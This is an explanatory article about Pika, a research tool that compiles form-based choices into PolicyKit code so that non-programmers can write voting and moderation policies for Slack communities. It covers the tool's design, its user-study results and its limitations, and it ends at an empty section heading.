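# Pika: letting non-programmers write enforceable rules for online communities

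## What problem was Pika built to solve?

Pika is a research system that lets people who cannot program write enforceable rules for an online community. Leijie Wang and Amy X. Zhang of the University of Washington built it with Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University and Julija Rukanskaitė of the Metagov Project, a community that studies and builds tools for online self-government. They described it in a paper, *Pika* (2023), and presented it in May 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The user fills in a web form, Pika turns the answers into code, and an older system called PolicyKit runs that code on the community's own platform. The prototype works with the chat service Slack.

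A typical rule might be that nobody can rename a channel unless a random jury of members approves. Wang and colleagues call such a rule a policy. It specifies which actions it governs and how the community decides whether to allow them. Ordinary community software has no way to encode such a policy.

### Administrators, moderators and everyone else

Slack, Reddit, Discord and Facebook Groups all distribute power through roles. Each member is usually an administrator, moderator or regular user, and each role carries a list of permissions. When somebody tries to delete a post or rename a channel, the software checks whether their role allows it. *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) traces this roles-and-permissions model to the file permissions of UNIX, an operating system then nearly fifty years old.

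Administrators have the most power because only certain roles may change permissions. A regular member who thinks an administrator is behaving badly can only complain or leave. In their *PolicyKit* slides, Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein describe the governments that fit this model as mostly "top-down, autocratic, and punitive".

The arrangement once made practical sense. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, recounts the history in *Governable Spaces* (2024). The bulletin boards of the late 1970s typically ran on a computer in somebody's home. The owner could shut the machine down at any moment and might face legal trouble over what visitors posted, so the software reasonably gave the owner final say. None of this applies to the founder of a Facebook group. The company owns the servers, and since 1996 American law has shielded platforms from most liability for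 what users do.

Schneider's explanation for why the pattern survived anyway is mostly economic. America Online rewarded its volunteer moderators with cheaper access, and the Department of Labor began asking whether this was underpaid work. Later platforms avoided such payments and offered moderators unchecked power as a perk instead. This interpretation rests on cases that Schneider admits to having selected, and it would be hard to test. Schneider also grants that a strong founder may suit a young community well, but objects that communities have nothing else to choose. *Modular Politics* (2020), which Zhang co-wrote, points out that the software most community platforms use lacks juries, term limits and formal debates.

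A few platforms work differently. Slashdot and Stack Overflow let users earn reputation points that unlock powers, and the game League of Legends had a jury system for disputes between players. But the platforms' developers designed these systems, and a Stack Overflow user who wants reputation to work differently can only petition the company.

### By hand, by bot or in code

A community that wants another form of government can run it by hand. Wikipedia is the best-known case. Its editors choose their administrators, debate major decisions publicly, and maintain more than 800 pages of policies and guidelines. Its software, MediaWiki, contains only a permissions model, so people do most of this work themselves, with some help from custom programs. In LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world of the 1990s, members could petition and vote, and the administrators, called "wizards", carried out the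 results. In 1996 the wizards took back a veto, arguing that LambdaMOO ran on a single physical machine whose owners were legally accountable.

Governing a community manually wears people out. The few members with the technical power to carry out decisions come under political pressure even when others made those decisions, and Zhang and colleagues link this burden to core contributors leaving. Schneider had tried to run groups democratically as an administrator and found that the tools barely helped. In *Implicit Feudalism* (2021), an essay for the University of Colorado Boulder, Schneider attributes the democracy of Wikipedia and of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, to "extensive planning and custom software", which few groups have the resources for.

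Bots, which are programs that act inside a community, take over some of the labour. Wang and colleagues cite a count of 1,601 registered bots on Wikipedia, and plugins for the game Minecraft that handle anything from temporary bans to sharing authority. But a community that adopts a ready-made bot also adopts its author's idea of what a community needs. For example, Reddit's AutoModerator lets moderators write rules that remove messages matching certain text patterns. It offers little beyond removal and does not take ordinary members' opinions into account. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) classes it as a tool that presupposes strong central leadership, and adds that communities moving towards democracy still lack widely available tools of production quality.

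The remaining option is to write the software oneself, which takes programming skill and knowledge of the platform's API, the interface through which outside programs send it commands. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier research on people who wanted Reddit bots found that non-programmers struggled with both and often could not judge whether their requests were feasible. A community can bring in an outside developer, but *Botender* (2025), a paper on how communities can design bots together, notes that such developers typically leave once the bot works, so they are not there to see how it affects the community or to adjust it.

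### PolicyKit: procedures in place of permissions

Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein built PolicyKit to make this last route much shorter. PolicyKit replaces the permission lookup with a procedure, meaning the steps that decide whether an action passes or fails. Unlike a lookup, which is immediate, a procedure may take days if people have to vote, so the software needs a way to keep an action pending.

The design separates actions from policies. An action is a single thing a member wants to do, such as renaming #news to #announcements. A policy is a rule for deciding whether actions may happen. For example, a policy that a random jury of three must approve any new channel name applies to every attempted rename. Zhang and colleagues took this separation from Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist and Nobel laureate who studied how communities manage shared resources. Her work led to the Institutional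 Analysis and Development framework, which describes people acting in particular situations under an existing structure of rules.

Ostrom also distinguished a group's ordinary rules from its rules for changing them, and found that in successful communities the people who live under the rules have a say in changing them. PolicyKit has a layer for each kind of rule. Platform policies govern everyday events such as posting a message or renaming a channel. Constitution policies govern changes to the government itself, such as adding a policy or appointing a moderator. A new community starts with one constitution policy, which requires a majority vote for any constitutional change. If the members would rather require two thirds, they have to pass that change by majority first, and any later change to the threshold then needs two thirds.

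To enforce any of this, PolicyKit has to override a platform that already has its own permissions. An administrator installs it and grants it administrative powers, which an administrator can later withdraw. PolicyKit then monitors events on the platform. When Adam renames the channel, Slack allows it because the jury is not part of Slack's own permissions. PolicyKit detects the change, checks it against the community's policies and, if one of them requires a vote, immediately changes the name back. It then posts a message asking for votes, collects them, and renames the channel again if the proposal passes. Members vote on the platform itself, using an emoji on Slack and Discord and a reply such as "+1" on Reddit, which does not reveal to outside programs who upvoted what.

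The approach therefore depends on outside programs being able to reverse actions on a platform. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues inspected four more platforms and judged Twitch, GitHub and Discourse suitable. They judged Facebook Groups unsuitable because it gave outside programs no way to reverse an action.

### A jury for channel names

A PolicyKit policy consists of six short functions, which the engine calls at different times. The 2020 paper prints the complete code for the jury rule, so we can follow Adam's rename through it.

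The engine first calls `filter`, which returns true for any channel rename on Slack, so the policy applies to Adam's action. Next, `initialize` runs once. It draws three usernames at random from the member list and stores them with the action, so that the same three people remain the jurors. Then `check` counts the jurors' yes votes and returns "passed" if there are at least two. If there are fewer and more than two days have gone by, it returns "failed". Otherwise it returns nothing, and PolicyKit treats the proposal as still open.

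Nobody has voted at this point, so the engine moves on to `notify`, which messages the three jurors and asks them to deliberate before voting. The engine runs `check` before `notify` to avoid sending needless messages. For example, PolicyKit's *Writing Policies* page notes that under a policy that holds back posts with profanity for review, a clean post can pass on the first check without a message to a moderator. After `notify`, a background task repeats `check` at intervals for every open proposal. Once a second juror votes yes, `pass` carries out the rename. If the two days run out first, `fail` runs, but in this policy it does nothing because the channel already has its old name back.

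In English, the policy fits on one line: a random jury of three must approve a channel rename by majority vote within two days. In the printed code, `check` never counts the no votes, so even if all three jurors vote against Adam's proposal within five minutes, it stays open for the full two days before failing. Most readers of the English version would assume that two no votes defeat the proposal immediately.

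The delay does little harm here, since the channel keeps its old name throughout, and one could even defend it as time for jurors to change their minds. Still, whoever wrote those few lines decided something about how juries work in that community, perhaps without noticing. There are other such decisions. The random draw includes all members, so Adam may end up on his own jury. And because `check` counts the votes before it tests whether the deadline has passed, a second yes vote that arrives after the deadline but before the next check still passes the proposal.

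PolicyKit's *Policy Examples* includes a newer example for channel renames that settles these details differently. It has no jury, so a single yes or no vote decides the proposal. It also has no deadline, so a proposal stays open until someone votes. Both versions are reasonable readings of "let's vote on channel names", but a community can only choose between them if someone there knows that the choice exists.

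### Why Python was the obstacle

PolicyKit handled the connection to Slack or Reddit, but its users still had to write those six functions in Python, a general-purpose programming language. The researchers often did this for them. In an interview with Josh Kramer, *Democratizing power in online communities*, Zhang recalled that members "would tell us what they wanted" and the team would then write it in Python. That can work for a handful of test communities, but not for the millions of groups that Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

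Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the coding requirement matters. First, a community without developers has to use the platform's default or bots made for others, even when its members would prefer to be governed differently. Second, in a community with developers, members who cannot read code lose their part in making the rules, because they cannot check whether a policy does what its author promised and struggle to object to it precisely. Non-technical leaders come to depend on whoever can program. *Botender* describes the same effect with bots, where the technical barrier has created an unintended hierarchy.

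The first of these reasons is hard to dispute. The argument about auditing needs more care, since people can object to software without reading its code. Wang and colleagues themselves cite a Wikipedia bot whose author had misjudged the community's norms. Editors, evidently provoked by the bot's behaviour alone, protested and demanded a way to opt out. But members can object only to behaviour they happen to see, and a case such as the unanimous jury could go unnoticed in a policy for a long time. PolicyKit publishes every policy on its website with a plain-language description, but the policy's author writes that description, and members who can't read code have to trust that it's accurate.

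Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein acknowledged in 2020 that requiring any programming would probably deter some non-technical members and give technical members more power, and that publishing the code would do little for people unable to judge it. They suggested templates that work like forms. Someone writing a "direct democracy" policy would enter only the minimum number of votes, the share needed to pass and the longest time allowed for voting, without seeing the underlying functions.

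Templates have their own drawback, and Wang and colleagues started from it. Someone who can easily change the numbers in a ready-made policy for channel renames may not know how to make it govern invitations instead. The researchers wanted a form that would give non-programmers nearly as much freedom as a programmer has when writing code, so they had to break policies into smaller parts than a template does.

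## How does Pika turn a form into an enforceable rule?

Wang and colleagues wanted Pika to require no programming and to give users nearly as much freedom as code does. These goals conflict because a tool for non-programmers is easy to use when it hides detail, and users can't change what it hides. For example, a "direct democracy" template with three boxes to fill in is very simple to use, but whoever wrote the template has already decided everything else.

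Pika hides code too, but in smaller pieces. Suppose a community wants to govern ten kinds of action by any of six voting methods. It would need 60 templates, one for each pairing, or 120 to offer each with and without reminders to vote. If users can combine separate parts for the actions, methods and reminder, 17 parts are enough. To govern invitations the same way as channel names, a user only has to swap the action.

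### What Pika took from "if this, then that"

Pika is most similar to IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service that carries out an action the user has chosen whenever a chosen trigger occurs. This kind of language is called declarative because the author states what should happen and leaves the steps to the system, whereas a Python programmer spells out each step. Wang and colleagues also drew on Vega-Lite, a declarative language for charts, when they designed a grammar for building policies from small parts.

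Like an IFTTT rule, a governance policy is triggered by an event. An IFTTT rule then runs automatically, but a policy may take two days, involve a dozen people and end in approval or rejection. Wang and colleagues also found existing tools like IFTTT too limited in what they could express. They cite work by Ur and co-authors from 2014, when IFTTT did not let users require several triggers at once. A Pika policy starts from a single kind of event, but its author can put several conditions on that event and then choose how people decide.

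### One policy, part by part

Take the rule that a jury must approve when an ordinary member renames #general on Slack. PolicyKit already separates the action from the procedure. Pika splits the action further into a base action and filters, and the procedure into a base procedure, decorators and executions. Wang and colleagues call all of these policy components. With three jurors, two yes votes and a limit of two days, the policy looks like this:

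| Kind of component | Choice | What the author fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Base action | `SlackRenameChannel` | Nothing |
| Filter on `initiator` | The member's role | Base User |
| Filter on `channel` | The channel | #general |
| Base procedure | Jury | Three jurors, two yes votes |
| Decorator | Time limit | Two days |
| Execution | `SlackPostMessage` | Where to post, and the text |

The base action is the kind of event the policy governs, in this case renaming a Slack channel. Slack's API determines which events outside programs can observe, so the author picks the base action from a finite list. `SlackRenameChannel` has three fields: `initiator` (who renamed the channel), `channel` (which one) and `new_name`. The policy's two filters limit `initiator` to members with the role Base User and `channel` to #general. There is no filter on `new_name`, so the policy applies whatever the new name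 is.

Each filter tests one field, and Pika joins filters with "and" but has no "or". A community that wants to protect #announcements as well as #general has to write a second policy that differs only in one filter. Covering two roles as well takes four policies, one for each pairing of role and channel, and anyone who later changes the size of the jury has to change it in all four. Wang and colleagues chose this restriction so that they could design each filter without working out how it might interact with the others. The repetition seems bearable for short rules, and a programmer could reduce it by writing a filter that accepts a list of channels, which would still test only one field.

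For the procedure, the rule's author first chooses the Jury and sets the number of jurors and yes votes needed. A decorator, named after the Python feature that adjusts how a piece of code behaves without rewriting it, sets the time limit. Other decorators remind people who have not voted, delay the counting of votes, or require every eligible voter to take part.

The execution comes last and posts a message about the result. The author does not need to add the renaming itself, because PolicyKit carries out the governed action when a proposal passes. Base actions and executions can look alike because both depend on what Slack allows outside programs to do, but a member has already taken the base action, while the system has yet to carry out the execution.

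### Connecting the parts

In the form, the author enters settings, which are the values each component needs. The role filter needs a role, the Jury needs a number of jurors, and `SlackPostMessage` needs text. The author sees a box for the number of jurors but not the code that selects them at random.

Pika records a setting's data type, such as number or text, and also its entity, meaning the kind of thing in the community that the value stands for, such as a user or a Slack channel. The entity is needed because the data type alone can't rule out many wrong answers. Slack identifies each channel internally by an ID, a string of random letters and digits, so the data type of a setting for the voting channel is text. A check on the type would accept a misspelt channel name or somebody's surname, and few members would know where to find the right ID. With the entity recorded, Pika can fetch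 the community's channels and offer their names in a list, while storing the ID. The ID also stays the same when a channel's name changes, which is useful in a policy about renaming channels.

A policy's components are separate pieces of code, but one may need information from another. A message that thanks the jurors, for example, has to include their names, which come from the component that draws juries. Pika passes this information through variables, which are values that one component makes available to others. The policy's author cannot set them directly. `SlackRenameChannel` supplies the channel that somebody tried to rename, and the Jury component supplies the list of selected jurors. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, the final message goes to the channel where the rename happened and reports the numbers of jurors and yes votes.

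Variables also let one policy cover many cases. If the author removes the filter on #general and tells Pika to hold the vote in whichever channel somebody tried to rename, the policy works for every channel, including ones created later. Without variables, the author would have to name a voting channel in advance.

*Modular Politics*, by Tan, Zhang and their co-authors, had already proposed governance modules with typed inputs and outputs. One module might produce a decision that another, possibly in a different community's system, turns into a rule change. Pika's variables connect only the parts of a single policy.

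### Filling in the form

The form has four steps: the base action with its filters, the base procedure, the decorators, and the executions. The form uses everyday language in place of these technical terms. At each step, a panel on the left lists and explains the options, and the settings for the chosen option appear on the right.

Pika keeps a list of the variables that the author's choices have created, and uses entities to determine which ones to offer. For example, the menu for the voting channel contains the community's channels and any variables that stand for a channel, but not the list of jurors. For message texts, however, an "Insert Variables" button gives access to every variable and setting, because an author may want to mention almost anything in a message, such as how many votes a proposal needed. Anyone who can read code can also open each component's source from the form.

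### From choices to code

When the author finishes, the web page gathers the choices into JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. At this stage the policy is only a record of the chosen components and their values. Pika's library of components is also in JSON. Each entry has a name, a description, a list of settings and a list of variables, and comes with a snippet of Python code.

Pika's compiler takes the code snippet for each chosen component, inserts the author's values and assembles the result into the functions that PolicyKit requires. The purpose of each function largely determines which parts of the jury policy go in it. The tests on role and channel go in `filter`, the random draw in `initialize`, the vote count in `check`, and messages about the outcome in `pass` and `fail`. According to PolicyKit's documentation, the functions do not share their working data, so the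 code also has to store the list of jurors where `check` can read it. A programmer handles these details once per component in Pika, whereas someone writing directly in PolicyKit has to handle them in every policy.

The compiler puts a decorator's code before the base procedure's code so that the decorator can override it. This order matters because a Python function stops as soon as it returns a result. In PolicyKit's 2020 jury policy, `check` counted the votes before it checked whether time had run out, so a late yes vote could still pass a proposal. A time limit that runs before the count can return "failed" first. But code in the same position could instead delay the count until two days have passed, so that jurors have time to change their minds. "Two days" could reasonably mean either, and a non-programmer depends on the component's description to know which one applies.

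This makes the definition of a decorator a little imprecise. Wang and colleagues describe decorators as leaving alone the way a procedure reaches its result, which is true of a reminder. But other decorators can change the outcome without changing how votes are counted. A deadline can defeat a proposal that would have passed a day later, and if every juror has to vote, one absent juror can keep a popular proposal from passing.

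Pika compiles the choices on the form into code, which makes it harder for a policy's description and its code to disagree, as they can in PolicyKit. A policy that lists three jurors will draw three jurors, provided the Jury component works as described. Members who cannot read code still have to trust the component, but they no longer have to trust each new policy's author to translate it into Python correctly.

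### What is in the library

The library covers common events on Slack, such as renaming a channel or inviting someone to one, and some that belong more to government, such as granting a role or editing a community document. It has nearly 20 filters, which test such things as users, texts, times and channels. Besides the jury, its base procedures include:

- Benevolent dictator: one trusted person decides.
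- Consensus voting: everyone, or nearly everyone, has to agree.
- Ranked voting: members put the candidates in order of preference. In the common instant-runoff form, the weakest candidate drops out and those votes move to each voter's next choice, until somebody has a majority.
- Quadratic voting: members buy votes with a limited supply of credits, and each extra vote on the same question costs more than the last. Plurality, a collaborative project that uses the method to approve contributions, charges *kv*² credits for *v* votes, where *k* is a constant. If *k* is 1, one vote costs one credit and three votes cost nine.
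- Liquid democracy: members vote themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust, who, as the website The Orbital explains, can pass it on again.

Some of these components overlap. For example, a majority vote with the threshold set close to 100% is effectively consensus voting. Wang and colleagues kept such duplicates on purpose, so that people could pick a procedure they already knew by name without having to work out that it is a special case of another.

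The procedures should also be the easiest part to move to other platforms. A vote needs little more than a place for discussion and a way to respond, such as an emoji or a reply, and most platforms have both. Base actions and executions are more closely tied to Slack. Before Pika can govern a new platform, a developer has to connect PolicyKit to it, and then someone has to write components for that platform's events.

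### What stays with programmers

In Pika, programmers write components and everyone else combines them into policies. This division works well if communities mostly want the same components. A programmer who adds a new voting method writes only that method, because existing components handle channel renames, reminders and announcements. Any community using Pika can then choose the new method. Wang and colleagues hoped that volunteers would expand the component library this way.

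In the prototype, however, programmers have to add components by editing the JSON library by hand. They must follow its format exactly and write code for PolicyKit, which offers little help with finding errors. A component for non-programmers also needs features that a programmer writing for personal use might skip, such as sensible default values, checks on what people enter, and a message for anyone who casts an invalid vote. Wang and colleagues proposed a second form, for programmers, that would ask for a component's description, settings, code and the variables it makes available. The form would also simulate a whole policy, because a component does nothing by itself.

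Not every part works with every other part, either. A reminder to voters is useless in a policy where a dictator decides. For now, the voting procedures use the same names for the settings they share, such as the eligible voters and the voting channel, and the decorators rely on those names. Wang and colleagues planned to replace this convention with a formal definition of what each group of procedures must provide, which would also help users see which decorators they can add.

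Component programmers also have a good deal of influence over how communities govern themselves. The number of jurors is a setting only because a programmer made it one. If the Jury component has no setting for whether two no votes end a proposal early, or whether the proposer can be a juror, its code fixes the answer for every community that uses it. But making every such choice a setting would produce a very long form, so someone has to judge which ones to include.

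### Where simplicity won

Wang and colleagues made the same kind of judgement about the language itself, giving up expressivity in several places to keep it simple. Commands are their clearest example. Many community bots respond to messages that start with a special word followed by details, such as a command to start an election followed by the candidates' names. The researchers had envisioned one generic filter that would recognise any command with any details after it. But people writing policies would then have had to work out whether a detail of unknown type was suitable for a particular setting, such as the list of candidates.

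Pika therefore uses narrower filters, such as one that accepts only a command followed by a list of community members. Because the details after the command must be people, Pika can offer those people as candidates. However, a command followed by a date or a channel needs its own filter, and if the library has none, the community again needs a programmer. Participants in the user study had trouble even with the narrow version.

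A smaller compromise concerns messages sent when a procedure begins, such as a note telling moderators that a vote has started. Sending a message is something the system does, so it would ordinarily count as an execution. Pika treats it as a decorator instead, so the executions step covers only what happens after the outcome.

Even the simplified language may be more than some communities need. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenCollective, a platform for managing group finances, where policies might only concern how to categorise and approve expenses. For such cases they imagined smaller apps built on Pika, each with a shorter form and a hand-picked set of components.

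## What did the user studies find?

Wang and colleagues tested Pika with ten non-programmers who had experience running online communities, and with seven programmers. They wanted to see whether non-programmers could write working policies in Pika, whether programmers would write policies faster in Pika than in PolicyKit code, and how many of the policies people want could be written in Pika.

### Ten non-programmers, two policies

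The non-programmers came from mailing lists about community governance. Each received $20 for a video call, which lasted 79 minutes on average. A researcher first spent about 18 minutes explaining Pika's basic concepts and showing the participant how to build a sample policy, a consensus vote on renaming channels. The researcher then asked the participant to write two policies while thinking aloud.

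In the easier task, a community wanted a consensus vote whenever someone invited a new person to its private channel, a policy with almost the same structure as the sample. In the harder task, a community wanted to elect its administrators. A member would start the election by posting `%voteadmin` followed by the candidates' names, and the others would then rank the candidates. Both tasks were presented as short stories, so participants had to work out which part of the story belonged in which part of the form.

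The researchers answered questions about the stories and the interface but otherwise kept quiet. If a participant spent more than five minutes on one part of a task without getting close, the researchers offered a hint or explained the answer, and counted the task as a failure.

Nine of the ten participants completed the invitation policy, taking 7.5 minutes on average. One person then had to leave, and seven of the remaining nine completed the election policy, taking 8.6 minutes on average. Both averages exclude the people who failed. The person who failed the invitation task had trouble navigating Pika, and the two who failed the election task got stuck on the typed command.

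That is a good result for people who were new to the software. However, people who subscribe to governance mailing lists probably already know what consensus and ranked votes are. An ordinary member of a Slack group might have to learn that as well as the software.

Participants were less enthusiastic about Pika than one might expect from their success rates. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 3.90 on wanting to use Pika frequently and 2.30 on needing a technical person's help. But they averaged only 2.80 on "I thought the system was easy to use", slightly below the neutral midpoint, and 2.90 on still having a lot to learn. With ten participants, one person moving from 2 to 4 would raise the ease-of-use average to exactly 3, so it is best to read these numbers as "undecided". Wang and colleagues conclude that non-programmers found Pika usable but needed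 to put some effort into learning it.

### Seven programmers, with and without Pika

The programmers came from the same kind of mailing lists and from a university computer science department's Slack channels. They all knew Python, and four had basic knowledge of PolicyKit. Each received $40 for a session, and sessions averaged 95 minutes.

The programmers began with the Pika tutorial and wrote both policies in Pika. Then a researcher introduced PolicyKit's syntax, went through the code for the sample policy with them, and gave them documentation for the functions they might need. Each programmer coded one of the two policies, chosen at random, because coding both would have taken too long. The researchers judged the code by reading it.

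| Who wrote the policy, and how | Invitation policy | Election policy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-programmers in Pika | 7.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Programmers in Pika | 3.6 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Programmers in PolicyKit code | 19.9 minutes | 21.6 minutes |

Every programmer finished both policies in Pika and the policy in code. Wang and colleagues compared each programmer's time in Pika with their time in code and found a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). If the two methods took equally long, a difference at least this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such studies.

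The programmers also found Pika less demanding than PolicyKit. On the Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, they rated Pika 2.66 points lower for mental demand and 2.17 points lower for effort, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Wang and colleagues measured usability with the System Usability Scale, which has ten statements about a system, half favourable and half unfavourable. Each answer earns zero to four points, with more points for agreeing with favourable statements or disagreeing with unfavourable ones, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100 (Clark, Dabkowski and colleagues, 2021, *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting*). Pika averaged 75.85 and PolicyKit 35.45. *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean* (Bangor, Kortum and Miller, 2009) gives a rule of thumb that a score in the 70s is acceptable and anything below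 70 is a cause for concern.

These averages may cover six people or seven. Wang and colleagues recruited seven programmers but write that "all 6" completed the policies in Pika, and they do not account for the seventh. The workload ratings also fit six people better. If all the ratings were whole numbers, six people could produce the average gap of 2.17 (13 divided by 6), but seven could not.

The sample is "extremely small" by the standard of Clark and colleagues, who apply that label to six or fewer respondents and warn that the usual way of calculating a margin of error works badly at that size. In one of their examples, five high scores produce a range that extends to 102.4 on a scale that stops at 100. As a rough guide, if the programmers' scores varied about as much as those in a simulation that Clark and colleagues modelled on past studies, which had a standard deviation of 19 points,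 the usual 95% range for Pika would run from about 56 to 96, or from "cause for concern" to "exceptional". So I would not rely on the label "acceptable". The 40-point gap between Pika and PolicyKit is much more reliable, since the same people rated both.

### Where "2.5 times faster" comes from

The best-known result of the studies is that non-programmers using Pika wrote policies about 2.5 times faster than programmers writing code. This figure comes from dividing the programmers' times by the non-programmers' times, which gives 2.7 for the invitation policy (19.9 divided by 7.5) and 2.5 for the election policy (21.6 divided by 8.6).

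This comparison changes both the tool and the people using it. Programmers were about five times faster with Pika than in code (5.5 times for invitations and 4.9 for the election), and about twice as fast with Pika as the non-programmers were. The figure of 2.5 is roughly that fivefold gain, halved because the non-programmers took twice as long. It is the more relevant number for a community deciding whether to give a policy to a non-programmer with Pika or a programmer with PolicyKit, but the programmers' own ratio is a better measure of how much time Pika itself saves.

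Leaving out the people who failed makes the non-programmers look faster. If everyone who failed had instead finished in 20 minutes, the average time would rise to about 8.8 minutes for the invitation policy and about 11.1 for the election, and the ratios would fall to 2.3 and 1.9. Twenty minutes is only a guess, and anyone who would never have finished can't be included in an average.

Wang and colleagues deliberately favoured the code condition in several other ways so that the comparison would not be too lopsided. Programmers could copy and adapt the sample policy's code. They could assume that every ranked vote was valid, so they did not have to write checks. They also did not have to debug anything, whereas in real use they would have to get the policy to run. They always used Pika first, so they already understood the concepts and had built the same policy in the form before coding it.

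The fixed order could also have hurt the code condition a little, since people reached the most demanding task at the end of a long session. A bigger issue is that nobody in the study was an experienced PolicyKit programmer. Participants spent much of their coding time working out how PolicyKit's engine works and searching the documentation for functions. This may be why the election took less than two minutes longer to code than the much simpler invitation vote, although with perhaps three or four people coding each policy, the small difference could easily be chance. Someone who had already written a dozen policies would presumably be quicker.

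The result also depends on what Pika's library contained. A Pika user could select ranked voting from a menu, while a programmer using PolicyKit had to write code to count the votes. Wang and colleagues report that programmers typically needed about 30 minutes to learn PolicyKit's conventions and write a simplified version of ranked voting. If Pika's library had lacked ranked voting, the non-programmers could not have finished the election policy without a programmer's help.

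It seems safe to believe that writing a policy in Pika is considerably faster than coding it in PolicyKit when the library has the right parts. The exact multiple is much less certain. The studies also timed only how long participants took to write a policy, and no participant had to use the result in a real community. The nearest evidence from a working community is a small 2023 pilot of a related tool, CollectiveVoice, which Metagov's *Project Spotlight* describes. Wang's 2026 publication list includes no later field study of Pika.

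### Trouble with typed commands

The election policy was hard because a single message, such as `%voteadmin` followed by three names, both starts the election and specifies the candidates. Programmers are used to commands that include extra information, called parameters, but the idea confused several of the non-programmers.

In the form, the difficulty was choosing between two similar filters for the text of a message. One accepts any message that starts with a given word. The other accepts only a command followed by members' names, and passes those names to the voting procedure. Both would pick out the right message, but participants often chose the simpler one and discovered the problem only when they reached the voting procedure and had no way to enter the candidates. Even those who succeeded spent a lot of time working out how to connect the names in the message to the candidates in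 the vote.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the form could show authors, as they write a policy, which actions it governs. That would probably catch many mistakes, but I'm not sure it would have caught this one. The policy governs the `%voteadmin` message with either filter, so the display might look correct. The author also needs to see what information the filter takes from the message. People in the study eventually noticed the mistake because the candidates were missing, but they would have no such clue if a policy with the wrong filter needed nothing from the message.

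Communities can't easily avoid this type of policy because so many bots are operated by commands. For example, PolicyKit's documentation includes a five-minute vote that someone starts with a command on Discord.

Participants also tended to avoid variables, even though many said they liked them. In the election task, the command always appeared in a channel named #governance. Almost everyone told Pika to hold the vote in #governance instead of using the variable for "the channel where the message appeared". Both choices work at first, but if the community later allowed the command in other channels, the vote would still open in #governance.

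### Half the time on wording

Four of the ten non-programmers spent half of their time on the messages Pika would send. They wanted, for instance, to summarize the votes in detail or to welcome a new channel member warmly. They therefore spent much less time on the rest of the form than the averages suggest.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that non-programmers bring something new to policy writing when they don't have to worry about code. They cite earlier research on Wikipedia, which found that the wording of notices to people whose contributions editors had rejected mattered. Their interpretation is plausible, but text boxes are also the most familiar part of any form, and people may have spent longer on them because they felt competent there. Either way, the time spent on wording was useful, because a member who loses a vote will read the message and will probably never look at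 the policy behind it.

### The policies people wanted

At the end of each session with a non-programmer, the researchers asked which policies the participant's community already carried out by hand or in software, and which ones they would like to create. If the library had the necessary components, the participant wrote the policy in Pika. Otherwise, they described it in terms of Pika's components. Participants proposed more than 25 policies in total.

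Pika's existing library could handle many of the policies participants wanted. Most of these put a decision to a vote, such as who may join a channel, who becomes a moderator, or what goes into the community's rules. One participant wanted Pika to delete any message in the #announcement channel that received more than five thumbs-down emoji and warn its sender. Others wanted automation without a vote, such as a `!mods` command to alert all moderators or a rule requiring a moderator to be invited to every new channel.

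Other policies fitted Pika's language but needed new components. The most common obstacle was that the prototype works only with Slack, while participants wanted to govern expenses on OpenCollective, the appointment of maintainers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and access to files on Google Docs. Some wanted different voting procedures, such as one requiring votes from representatives of several groups of users. They also asked for private ballots, reminders by direct message and a display of the time left to vote.

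Wang and colleagues conclude that Pika's language can express most of the policies that participants proposed, but they do not give exact numbers for each group. A policy that the language can express may still need weeks of work before it runs. The timing of the question probably also affected the proposals, because participants had just spent an hour with Pika's menus. One of them praised the system because "it starts exposing what options are available". Seeing those options helps people who had never considered a ranked vote, but it also makes them more likely to propose things that Pika can do.

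Participants also had trouble describing the policies because they weren't always sure which kind of component they needed, and users have to know this to find the right menu in the form. One proposal, for example, let a dictator override a consensus decision. This could be a new base procedure that mixes dictatorship with consensus voting, or a decorator that gives certain people's votes more weight. The confusion is understandable because the definition of a decorator is imprecise, and Wang and colleagues treat both answers as possible.

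### Events and lasting conditions

A few proposals did not fit Pika's language at all. One participant wanted an election for new administrators if a channel's administrator had been inactive for a month. Another wanted to remove any user with more than 10 warnings.

These policies depend on a state, a condition that is true or false at any given time, whereas a Pika policy needs an event, which happens at a particular moment. Wang and colleagues take this distinction from *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015). Pika's restriction comes from PolicyKit, which relies on webhooks, the messages that a platform sends to outside programs when something happens. Slack sends a message when a member renames a channel, for example, but not when an administrator has been inactive for a month.

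Policy authors can sometimes get around this by replacing a state with the event that brings it about. Wang and colleagues give the example of a policy that applies when a user receives a tenth warning. The rewording takes some care, since "more than 10 warnings" would mean the eleventh. It can also change who the policy affects. A user who already has 12 warnings when the community adopts the policy meets the condition "more than 10 warnings" immediately, but will never trigger a policy that applies on the eleventh warning, because they have already received it.

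A rule that calls an election when an administrator has been inactive for a month is harder to support, because no event marks the end of that month. A community could let any member request an election with a command, but then someone would have to notice the inactivity, which the participant wanted to automate. Wang and colleagues plan to have the system check such conditions at regular intervals.

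Regular checks would make these policies possible, but people might still misunderstand them. If a policy starts an election when an administrator has been away for a month, that condition is still true the next day, and the policy's author may not realise they have to specify whether the system should start another election. In two user studies of similar "if this, then that" rules, Huang and Cakmak found that people disagreed about what a given rule would do and made errors when writing rules for a particular behaviour. Pika's participants found it more natural to describe states than to rephrase them as events.

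Careful wording in the form may help less than hoped. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) studied 85 non-programmers, who tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. But "when" did not reliably help them tell an event from a state, and worked about as poorly as "if".

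## What happens when real communities hand their rules to software?

A community that adopts Pika or PolicyKit may already have rules written for people. Turning these into rules a program can run is harder than it looks, because people reading ordinary rules fill in what the writers left out.

### What written rules leave out

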